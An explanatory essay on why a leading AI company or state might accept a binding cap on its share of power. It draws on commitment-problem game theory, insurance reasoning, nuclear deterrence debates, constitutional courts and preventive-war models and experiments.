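# Why a leading AI developer or state would accept a binding cap on its own power

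## What a binding cap would ask of a leader

A binding cap on power is an agreed limit on the share of total power that any one actor may hold, backed by penalties or physical barriers so that the actor cannot drop the limit at will. Similar ideas appear in constitutions that split a government's powers, in competition law and in arms control treaties. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the idea because some researchers expect that whoever gets far enough ahead could become stronger than everyone else combined. A cap agreed beforehand could prevent that, but it would need the consent of the party with the most to give up. It is not obvious why that party would consent, or why anyone would trust its commitment if it did.

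The leader is the company or state now ahead in AI, or likely to be ahead when AI becomes decisive. OpenAI can serve as the example of a leading company. From the electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that the company had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. Anthropic, a close competitor, had significantly less at the end of 2025. The United States can serve as the example of a leading state. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's advanced AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Such a lead can still be lost, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that nothing guarantees an American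 win in a race with China.

Power is harder to measure. It ordinarily means the ability to get one's way against resistance, and it has no agreed unit. Chips are one possible measure. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so that a country's strength would come to depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. But a country can have far more resources than a rival and still have limited leverage over it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, which gives the United States some 94% of the two combined, but that Washington's hold over Moscow is limited because Russia can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. A cap written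 in chips or national income could therefore leave the weaker side with much more or much less real power than its share of either. Anyone drafting a real cap would have to settle what it measures, and the example below assumes that this has been done.

### Two actors and a ceiling of 75%

Suppose a leader and a rival hold all the power that matters, totaling 100 points, and agree that neither may hold more than 75. Whichever side ends up weaker then keeps at least 25.

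If the leader has 60 points of power today and the rival has 40, a cap of 75 percent of their combined power does not constrain the leader yet. If advances in AI would otherwise shift the split to 90 against 10, the leader would have to transfer 15 points to the rival, hold back its own growth, or help the rival grow to comply. Helping the rival grow would be a large task, because if the leader kept all 90 points, the rival would have to triple from 10 points to 30 to hold a quarter of the new total of 120.

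When there are only two actors, a cap on one's share of power guarantees the other a minimum share, but this no longer holds with three. If three actors were each limited to 75%, two of them could together hold all the power and leave the third with none, so a cap among many parties would also need guaranteed minimums or some limit on alliances.

A cap also differs from a promise of good behaviour. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would acquire AI that lets it overwhelm its adversaries and credibly commit not to use it that way. Under a cap, the leader would not have that overwhelming advantage. They admit that the border is blurry, since a state might own very powerful AI and verifiably refrain from turning it into weapons, which could be described as either a cap or restraint.

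### Signing and complying

A leader decides today, with a 60 to 40 lead, whether to sign the cap. Later, when its lead would otherwise have grown to 90 to 10, it must decide whether to comply, and by then it may be strong enough to refuse.

The same difficulty arises in private life. Suppose a young woman wants to train as a pilot but cannot pay the fees. She offers her uncle a tenth of her salary for fifteen years if he pays them. Both would gain, but he knows he could not make her pay once she has her licence. If he doubts her word, he keeps his money and she never becomes a pilot. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides want fails because one side will later be free to break it. Her freedom to default hurts her, so a loan contract that a court will enforce helps her by taking that freedom away.

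The same reasoning applies to the cap. Suppose the leader values every point of power equally and the penalty for breaking the agreement is worth 10 points to it. A breach would gain it 15 points and lose it 10, so it would break the agreement. The rival can work this out in advance. It expects to end up with 10 points whether or not the leader signs, so it has no reason to give anything in return, whether by accepting limits of its own, supplying something the leader needs or calling off plans for sabotage. Even a sincere leader can get nothing for its signature, because the rival cannot observe its sincerity. If the penalty were 20 points, a breach would leave the leader worse off, so the rival could count on its 25 points and would have a reason to offer something in return. The leader therefore does better under the heavier penalty. What it can get for signing depends on whether the rival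 expects it to comply, so the question of compliance has to be settled first, even though compliance comes later.

Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge to act, or not to act, in some way in the future, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the pledging side will uphold. In game theory, a commitment is credible only if upholding it will be the rational choice when it falls due. Real governments may believe pledges that fail this test.

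A rival may also only partly believe the leader's promise. If it gives the leader an even chance of keeping its word, it expects 17.5 points, which is still worth something. Patell and Guest argue similarly that an adversary unsure whether the United States could win overwhelming power, or would want to abuse it, needs less reassurance than one that is certain of both. It may also need the promise to last only until it catches up. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The penalty must still amount to 15 points on the day of the breach, when the leader may be so much stronger that a loss that looks heavy now would matter little to it (the power shift problem).

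### Could AI give one actor everything?

How much the leader would give up under the cap depends on what it could gain above 75%. The most it could gain is what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. Whether AI could provide such a lead is disputed.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of a data company, think a lead in AI could let one state dominate the others, because AI could do AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that matches a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The first state to do this might then invent weapons faster than others could counter them. The three distinguish "subnuclear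 dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries but must still fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can disarm them too, for instance by making the oceans transparent and so exposing nuclear submarines. They do not recommend trying for a monopoly because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, includes a bolder view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who holds that a lead of only months could be decisive and that the resulting military edge would prevail even against nuclear deterrents.

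Doubters concentrate on the nuclear step. Patell and Guest note that a decisive advantage requires keeping the harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite a forthcoming analysis in which Coates judges this unlikely. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the conditions to 80,000 Hours. An attacker would have to destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that stop whatever survives. Submarines alone make the first of these daunting. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of water that radar barely penetrates, and a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well for stretches of the Cold War, but missing even one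 would ruin the attack.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. He adds that the defender has many cheap countermeasures, including decoys, control systems with no outside connection and random choices that no intelligence could predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker, because a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities ahead of time.

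The best recent reply is Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. If an extra missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles more cheaply than a defender can stop them. If AI takes over most of the engineering and the interceptor falls to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender has the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI would also make dense fleets of radar and laser satellites affordable, and these could detect submarines. His prices are only illustrations, though, and he has to extrapolate from progress in software to aerospace engineering, where AI is much less proven. Cheap interceptors also wouldn't stop a bomb delivered in a shipping container.

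Much of the disagreement is about whether a threatened state would have time to respond. Fearon and Winter-Levy assume that it can respond to each new danger, while Lalwani concedes that a very fast take-off in AI could change the calculation. On present evidence, a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state looks improbable, but not so improbable that a government could ignore it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

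This dispute affects how much a leading state would give up by accepting a cap. If the doubters are right, it gives up little by stopping at 75%, because its rivals' nuclear weapons already limit what it could do with the rest. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, it gives up a great deal, and a leader that seized the last quarter would be very hard to punish.

### A company has a government above it, and a state does not

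OpenAI operates under American law, so Congress could write a cap into statute, inspectors could check compliance, and a court could fine the company or order its break-up. The cap would be binding, which means only that OpenAI could not drop it at will. OpenAI's suppliers also have leverage over it. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

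This is the basis of the argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on what might follow the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. If progress after AGI were fast enough, the project that built it could become a de facto world government. The note compares three kinds of project: a private company, a single government and a group of governments. It rates the company least likely to become one, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. Forethought presents the note as unfinished work. The argument also depends on officials noticing in time, and a company whose AI improved suddenly might get past the point where anyone could step in.

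Government intervention, however, would transfer the company's power to the state. Forethought expects a government to take charge of any private project that came close to AGI, and in the two-actor example the company's 90 points would then become the state's. Foreign rivals may treat the company and the state as one even before a formal takeover. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. They also note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received defence awards, with a ceiling of $200 million. A cap on the company would reassure its commercial competitors and citizens at home, but a foreign government would want to know what binds the state behind it.

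Hendrycks and his co-authors adopt the standard premise that no central authority stands above states. A state can pass laws that limit its own power, but it can also repeal them or interpret them narrowly. American presidents have relied on narrow readings of the rules on going to war. Patell and Guest recall that the executive branch defended air strikes in Libya in 2011 by arguing that they were not "hostilities", and strikes in Syria in 2018 by arguing that they fell short of war in the constitutional sense.

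The remaining option is pressure from other states, which Forethought thinks could work through threats of war or by withholding parts that the chip industry needs. This requires the other states to still have some strength. In the example, the cap protects the rival's 25 points, which are also most of what the rival could use to enforce the cap. Rendall and colleagues observe that if a state gained a decisive advantage, international relations could pass from anarchy to hierarchy, with nobody left in a position to object.

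### Five reasons to sign

Pimpale raises the objection that the leading nation has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only the laggard. A leader might still sign for any of five reasons, each of which depends on a condition.

1. It may doubt that it will win, which is a reason to sign only if the cap would also hold against whoever overtakes it.
2. It may fear sabotage or war from weaker rivals, provided that they are able to attack and would believe the cap enough to hold back.
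3. It may want to bind its rivals, and for that they must accept the same limit and let others check that they keep to it.
4. Allies, customers, staff or regulators may cooperate more readily with a leader that limits itself, but this counts only while the leader needs something that they can withhold.
5. Others may offer it a share of the gains from AI, or some other payment, which has to be worth more to the leader than the power it gives up.

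## How doubt about winning makes a cap worth accepting

A cap would limit a leader's power if it won, but it would also protect the leader if a rival overtook it, because the rival would have to obey the same limit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this idea to the United States and China. Before either country builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, both could bind themselves to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whoever gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both could want this because a country would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of it. The average outcome is the same, but the gamble has an 80% chance of leaving the country with nothing.

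### The leader's calculation

Let q be the leader's chance of winning outright if there is no cap, and let u be the value it puts on a given share of power, running from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Without a cap, the leader ends up with everything or nothing. Under the 75% cap from the two-actor example, it ends up with three quarters if it wins and one quarter if it loses. It should therefore accept the cap if

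q·u(0.75) + (1 − q)·u(0.25) > q·u(1) + (1 − q)·u(0)

Rearranging the terms shows what the leader is weighing:

(1 − q)·[u(0.25) − u(0)] > q·[u(1) − u(0.75)]

The left side is the chance of losing times what the cap saves a loser, and the right side is the chance of winning times what a winner gives up under the cap.

Suppose the leader values power in proportion to its share, so that half the power is worth half as much as all of it. A leader with a 70% chance of winning can then expect 70 points without the cap and 60 with it, so it refuses. It would accept only if its chance were below 50%. The rival makes the same calculation with the odds reversed, so if both value power this way and agree on the odds, they will never both gain from a cap.

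Suppose the value of a share of power is its square root. The first quarter of all power is then worth 0.5 and the last quarter only 0.13. The leader with a 70% chance of winning has an expected value of 0.70 without the cap and 0.76 with it, so it accepts. It would accept at any chance below about 79%. If the rival values power the same way, the same threshold applies to it, so both sides sign whenever the leader's chance is between about 21% and 79%.

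The curve describes how quickly additional power becomes less valuable to an actor. For a government, the first quarter of the available power might secure survival, self-rule and a decent life for its citizens, while the last quarter might add little beyond control over foreigners. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to create so much wealth that even a partial share would be enormous. They argue that a country should much prefer a guaranteed 80% of that wealth to an 80% chance of getting all of it and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

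Some actors value their share differently. One that cares only about total control gets no value from 75% or from 25%, so it refuses a cap at any odds. A less extreme actor, whose value is the square of its share, gains seven times as much from the last quarter as from the first, so it refuses unless its chance of winning is below 12.5%. Moral ambition can have a similar effect. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), people with impartial moral aims may value resources more nearly in proportion to the amount, since more resources let them do more good. A leader convinced that it would use power well may therefore be harder to persuade than one that only wants to be safe and rich.

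The guaranteed quarter must also be secure. The cap wouldn't protect the leader if a rival with 75 points could easily crush the remaining 25, or if the rival wouldn't comply. With the square-root curve, a leader that thinks a victorious rival has only an even chance of honouring the cap would accept it only if the leader's own chance of winning were at most 65%, instead of 79%. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the 2026 argument, objected that powerful parties have often dishonoured such deals.

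### Deals made before anyone knows the winner

The fuller version of the argument, in Forethought's 2026 paper, uses a curve that flattens faster. The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Whoever gains a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000, and the other falls to 1. Value rises with the logarithm of resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, each country would trade its gamble for any guaranteed amount above 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000, which both would prefer to the gamble as long as the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

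Outside that range a deal is still possible, but only if it favours the likely winner. The table shows the smallest share of the 10,000 units that each side would accept in Forethought's model, and the surplus left for them to bargain over.

| American chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
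| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

Waiting tends to shrink the surplus. Forethought assumes that both sides have the same information and use it rationally, so today's odds are the best guess about tomorrow's. If the odds are even and a year of news will push them to 90–10 one way or the other, the surplus will fall from 98% to 60%. News can also bring uneven odds closer together, which raises the surplus, but in this model the losses outweigh the gains on average.

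A clear favourite may still want to hold out. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, a rule that splits the surplus equally gives it about 58% of everything today. If it waits for news that will make its chance either 70% or 90%, the same rule will give it 53% or 70%, a prospect it values as highly as a sure 61%. China can get 42% today, but if it waits it will get 47% or 30%, which it values as highly as a sure 38%. Both would therefore do better with a deal today at 61.5% to 38.5% than by waiting. Forethought's answer to the hold-out problem is that the weaker side can give up some of its share to get an early signature.

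The range of acceptable odds is wide because the loser falls to one unit in 10,000, which is close to ruin. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, the same curve would make an even split attractive to both only at odds of winning between about 27% and 73%. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore reduce both what a leader gives up by signing and the severity of the loss it would be insuring against.

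Forethought worries most that parties might sign a deal before they understand what they are giving away, and it suggests safeguards such as grounds for voiding the deal.

### How long a lead lasts

All of this requires real doubt about who will win. Epoch AI's index of AI capability combines more than 50 standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks and in no case as long as 100 days. The lead has since changed again, and a chart by Globaia based on the index showed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in front in November 2026.

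These figures somewhat exaggerate how insecure the leading company is, because they count models rather than companies. OpenAI built five of the six models with the longest leads. One of them, o1, directly replaced another, o1-mini, so the figures include a change of leader during a 194-day period when OpenAI stayed in front. Epoch AI also warns that some changes of leader rest on differences within the margin of error.

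Followers are close behind too. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. A country's lead is steadier. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. OpenAI or Anthropic therefore has more reason than the American government to fear losing.

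A company with several rivals can be the favourite and still be likely to lose. For example, the front-runner among four companies might have a 30% chance of winning all 100 points of power. A cap could hold the winner to 85 points and guarantee the others 5 each. If the front-runner values power in proportion to its share, it expects 30 points without the cap and 29 with it, so it narrowly refuses. If it values power on the square-root curve, the cap raises its score from 0.30 to 0.43, which gives it a strong reason to sign.

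Even a small lead could become decisive if AI comes to do most of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human researchers. Their figure combines a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power. If a single developer's effort grew that fast, it would have 1.5 times the research effort of a rival seven weeks behind and 6.5 times that of a rival seven months behind. Those ratios would stay constant as long as both grew at the same rate, and would rise only if the leader's extra effort sped up its own progress further.

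MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a leader could also make its lead permanent by using it to seize resources. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and much of that land still supports its power. A country that reached the resources of the solar system first might outgrow all others without fighting.

Epoch AI's record mostly covers years in which people did the research, so it can't show whether leads will compound once AI does it. Compounding would favour whoever is ahead when it starts, and a company that leads today has weak grounds for expecting to be ahead then. For companies, the prospect of compounding raises the stakes while leaving the winner uncertain, which is when a cap is worth most as insurance. The United States has stronger grounds for expecting to be ahead, so its government has less reason to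 accept a cap as insurance.

### Courts as insurance

Politicians face a similar choice when they write a constitution, and their record offers a test of the argument. Politicians who hope to govern sometimes create a constitutional court that can strike down the acts of whoever governs. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, explains this as insurance. Politicians design the institutions before they know who will win the election held under them. Those who expect to lose want a strong court, while those who are confident of staying in power want few limits on what they can do. In Ginsburg's account, designers choose a court if the probability of losing, times the harm they would suffer from losing, exceeds the harm of having judges who may not rule as the designers want. A court also becomes more attractive if its judges look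 loyal to the designers.

Ginsburg's inequality has the same form as the leader's. He also notes that a party needn't dislike risk to want a court. A party with a one-in-four chance of governing will probably be out of power, so a court that restrains the government is more likely to help it than hurt it.

A competing theory held that strong courts exist to reassure small parties, so the larger the dominant party, the stronger the court should be, because the others would demand more protection before agreeing to a constitution. The insurance theory predicts the reverse, since a dominant party expects to govern and wants flexibility. Ginsburg tested the two theories on 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe, by comparing features of each court with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. Courts tended to be more powerful and independent where politics was divided or deadlocked,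 as the insurance theory predicts. With only 18 cases, though, something else about those countries could explain the pattern.

*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2014), a later and much larger study, compared several explanations using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. Its statistical model controlled for fixed differences between countries and allowed for countries influencing one another. The study found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of constitutional review, and no general evidence that ideas, federalism or the spread of international norms did.

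The fit is imperfect. Ginsburg wrote in 2002 that autocrats have no need for judicial review, but *Models of Constitutional Review*, a later draft chapter by Ginsburg and Versteeg, reports that nearly three-quarters of constitutions provide for it, including those of many non-democracies. However, a court that exists on paper may not restrain anyone. According to the chapter, former French colonies in Africa copied France's constitutional council but saw little judicial politics because many were one-party states.

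France shows how a limit on power can later protect the side that accepted it. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing let minority groups of legislators challenge laws before the Constitutional Council. Whatever he intended, the reform gave the Socialists' opponents a way to contest laws they had failed to stop in parliament. After the Socialists came to power in 1981, the council became a means of restraining their more radical plans.

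Courts are an encouraging precedent for signing a cap, but less so for complying with one. A court costs little to run, whereas the cap could require a winning leader to give up a quarter of everything. A governing party knows that it may lose a later election, so it has a reason to leave the court alone. A company or state with a decisive strategic advantage might not fear losing power later. Ginsburg observes that designers want the bargain to hold even if they would try to defect after winning.

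### Overconfidence, secrecy and unequal odds

The leader decides based on the odds it believes in, which may be wrong. Executives who have raised billions on the promise of winning are unlikely to underrate their chances. Forethought's model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, so this problem can't arise in it. If leader and rival each put their own chance at 85%, both refuse the 75% cap on the square-root curve, although they can't both be right. If each puts its chance at 75%, both accept. Both sides can therefore be fairly overconfident and still accept a cap. Forethought's even split allows for more overconfidence, since each side would accept it up to a believed chance of about 92%.

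Secrecy can be a bigger obstacle to a cap than optimism. Suppose the leader has tested a model it hasn't released, and the results put its chance of winning at either 90% or 10%. The rival knows only that the two results are equally likely, so it estimates the leader's chance at 50%. If the leader knew no more than that, both sides would sign. But a leader that knows its chance is 90% will refuse. If the leader does sign, the rival can infer that the leader's chance is 10% and its own is 90%, so the rival refuses. The cap fails either way. If the possible results had been 70% and 30%, the leader would have signed in both cases, and the secret would have done no harm.

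Public indices give little protection against secrets about unreleased models, because Epoch AI dates each lead from a model's release. The two sides could instead sign the cap before the decisive tests, or let outsiders examine those models.

Two sides with unequal odds can still bargain over the size of the cap if both know the odds. On the square-root curve, a leader with a 70% chance of winning would accept a cap as low as 50%, an equal split. The lowest cap it would accept rises to 78% when its chance of winning is 80%, to 95% when its chance is 90%, and to 99% when its chance is 95%. The rival would prefer any of these caps to its slim chance of winning, provided that it expected the leader to comply. But a rival left with only 1% to 5% of the total could do little to punish a breach, so the caps that a near-certain winner would accept are also the hardest to enforce.

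## How fear of attack by weaker rivals can make a leader limit itself

A leader that is almost certain to win the AI race gains little insurance from a cap, but it may still worry that a rival will attack before it wins. In the two-actor example, the rival has 40 points of power today and can expect to have 10 later, so if it means to resist, its best chance is now. A leader might limit itself to remove the rival's reason for a preventive attack, which is war or sabotage that a side begins because it expects to be much weaker later.

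### Why a side that is losing ground might attack

War destroys things of value, so both sides should usually prefer a deal. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 40 from the war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that such a deal exists whenever fighting is costly.

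Powell builds on a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, which gave three reasons why states might fight rather than make a deal. They may misjudge each other, because each has reason to bluff about its strength. They may be fighting over something that is hard to divide. Or they may have no way to bind themselves to a deal, which is called the commitment problem.

A shift in power can create a commitment problem even if neither side is aggressive or misinformed. Once the rising side is stronger, it can demand a larger share, and the declining side will have to accept because a war would then go badly for it. Nobody could hold the rising side to a promise not to do this, so the declining side can count only on what it can get today and the little it could still defend later. If it expects more than that from a war today, it attacks.

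Powell describes a second route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state may decide that arming itself indefinitely to deter an opponent would cost more than fighting once to try to remove the threat. A country that had to match a rival's spending on data centres year after year might reason the same way.

### When the shift is large enough to cause war

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, turns the argument into a model with two periods. In each period, the two sides divide a stake worth 1. The rising side proposes a split, and the declining side either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Let p1 and p2 be the rising side's chances of winning a war now and later, d the weight that the declining side puts on the second period, and c its cost of war. No peaceful outcome exists if

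p2 > ((1 + d)/d)·p1 + ((1 − d)/d)·c

The condition compares the declining side's payoffs from fighting now and from accepting a deal. Fighting now gives it an expected payoff of (1 − p1)(1 + d) − c. A deal gives it at most 1 + d(1 − p2 − c), which is the whole stake today plus what it could still win by fighting later.

Suppose both sides value the stake in proportion to their share, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1 for both, and the rising side has a 40% chance of winning a war today. War follows if its later chance exceeds about 86%. If that chance will be 95%, fighting now is worth 1.04 to the declining side, while peace is worth at most 1, because by the second period the declining side would be too weak to demand anything.

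The rising side suffers from this war too, since it can expect only 0.4 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.66 from it. If it instead holds its future chance of winning at the 86% threshold and gives up the whole stake in the first period, it can claim about 96% of the stake in the second period, which is worth 0.86 today. Accepting less power therefore gains it 0.2, which equals the two sides' combined savings in war costs. It could also accept a lower ceiling without losing anything. At 60%, the declining side would expect more in the second period and ask for less today, so the rising side's total would still be 0.86.

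### A leader that is already ahead

The rising side in these numbers starts out weaker, but an AI leader may already be the stronger side. Suppose the leader's 60 points in the two-actor example give it a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting now is then worth 0.4 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.66 to the rival, so the leader can prevent an attack by offering it part of today's stake. In this version of the model, the rival never attacks, however strong the leader expects to become.

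The answer changes if the future matters much more than the present, as it would if a lead in AI lasted for decades. Suppose the second period is worth nine times as much as the first. Fighting now is then worth 3.9 to the rival. If the leader's chance of winning a war will rise to 90%, peace is worth at most 1.8 to the rival, so it attacks. If a cap holds the leader's chance to 75%, peace is worth 3.15, so the rival still attacks. It holds back only if the leader's chance stays at or below about 67%. A 75% cap might therefore be worthwhile as insurance but fail to prevent an attack.

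How much the leader gains by limiting itself depends on the cost of war. The table keeps the other numbers the same and varies this cost, measured against today's stake of 1.

| Cost of war to each side | What attacking now is worth to the rival | Does it attack a leader headed for 90%? | What the leader gains by stopping at 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | No | 0 |

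The leader gains most from a cap on its own power when war would be very destructive but the weaker rival would still choose it. The leader has little reason to avoid a war that would do little damage, and if war would be ruinous enough, the rival would not attack even without a cap.

### Giving up power in advance

Most models of war assume that power shifts by itself while the two sides bargain over territory or money. Chadefaux asks why the rising side wouldn't offer to limit its future power. In his model, the two sides can also bargain over the resources that decide who would win a war, and he proves that war then never happens, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising side could break a promise to share later, but if it has already given up the weapons, it no longer has the strength to back larger demands.

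This favours a cap over a promise of good behaviour. But it assumes that resources stay as divided in the deal until the next round of bargaining. For AI, that would require ways to hand over capability or lock it up.

States have sometimes agreed to limit their own power. After the First World War, the United States announced plans for a navy "second to none", and its economy was large enough to outbuild Britain's fleet. Even so, it accepted limits alongside Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. By Chadefaux's account, the agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He quotes officials who took the rivalry between Britain and the United States seriously, but it is hard to know whether the two would have fought without the treaty.

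His other examples show different ways of making such a deal. In 1951, France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and fine violators, though it couldn't physically enforce its rulings. Germany could keep growing, and France would have early warning if those industries turned towards war. In 1772, Russia calmed Austria's fears about Russian victories over Turkey by sharing out Polish land, so Poland lost territory to keep the peace between its neighbours. Two AI powers could likewise reassure each other through a deal that harms everyone else.

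### Which of the exceptions describe AI

War can still happen in Chadefaux's model when the source of power is also a source of wealth. A state can scrap warships without making its people poorer, but territory supports both an economy and an army. If the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, it may refuse to give up income now to secure peace later.

AI fits this exception closely, because the same chips can serve paying customers and military planners. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so hard to separate that inspectors would have to look into both the economic and military secrets of states. Impatience is harder to assess. Chadefaux suggests that autocracies are more patient than democracies, so a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair.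 China and the United States would be such a pair if AI widened the American lead. He adds that nobody can directly observe a government's patience, so this remains a guess.

A second exception arises when a state has more than one rival. If it weakens itself to calm one, it also becomes weaker against the others, which may be worse for it than a war with the first. The American government has only one close rival in AI, so this should matter less to it than to a company such as OpenAI, which has several.

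Some capabilities, such as engineers' knowledge, are also hard to divide or hand over. Chadefaux replies that such knowledge mostly multiplies the value of material resources, so a state can offset it by giving up more of those resources. Suppose a leader's power is the square root of the product of its chips and its know-how. If better algorithms make its know-how four times as effective, it must cut its chips to a quarter to keep its power the same. A fixed limit on chips alone would therefore allow the leader more power as algorithms improved.

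A sudden jump in power would be harder to handle. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon, which moves it from one level of power to another with nothing in between. If AI that can do its own research arrived in the same way, the leader might have to choose between giving up too much and giving up too little. If power instead grew with the number of chips available to run the AI, the leader could still give up part of it.

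His last exception is domestic politics. A leader who gives up power may face a severe backlash at home. After Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed another naval agreement in London in 1930, which the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason, someone tried to kill him. A later government may also abandon the limits, which is the type shift problem. Any AI treaty that a new president could leave has the same problem.

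### Attacks based on suspicion

In all of these models, both sides can see how fast power is shifting. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dropped this assumption in a 2014 article on preventive war, treating arming as a choice that others may fail to notice. If everyone can see a state arming, the threat of war deters it and peace holds. If arming can stay hidden, a state may hope to finish before anyone reacts. Others know this and may attack on weak evidence, even when the state isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

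A leader in AI could face the same suspicion. Its data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what runs inside them. A leader that quietly stopped at 67% would still look dangerous to a rival that suspected a secret project. Fear of attack therefore gives the leader a reason to accept inspection as well as a limit.

Better information makes an attack less likely only if it is reassuring. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it grew surer that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. If inspectors found that a leader was breaking its cap, rivals might attack sooner.

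### Preventive war in a laboratory

In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang tested the theory on students at a university in Nanjing. Each game had a rising player and a declining player, who divided two pots of 10 tokens one after the other. The rising player proposed each split, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each of them 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight over the first pot but only a 30% chance if it waited for the second.

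The declining player would get 11 tokens on average by fighting at once. The rising player could offer at most the 10 tokens in the first pot, and its promises about the second pot were not binding. Standard game theory therefore predicts war every time. The researchers then varied the rules, with these results.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Games with a war in the first stage | Rising player's average earnings, in tokens |
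|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% | 3.7 |
| Declining player's first chance cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% | 6.1 |
| Rising player's offer for the second pot is binding | Peace | 44.3% | 3.6 |
| Players chat for two minutes first | War | 28.9% | 6.4 |
| Same two players for 20 rounds | War | 37.4% | 5.6 |
| A fight costs each player 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% | 5.8 |
| A fight costs each player 1 token | War | 71.8% | 4.8 |

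The changes mostly moved behaviour in the direction theory predicts, but by much less. Players often kept the peace when war should have been inevitable, and often fought when a peaceful deal was available.

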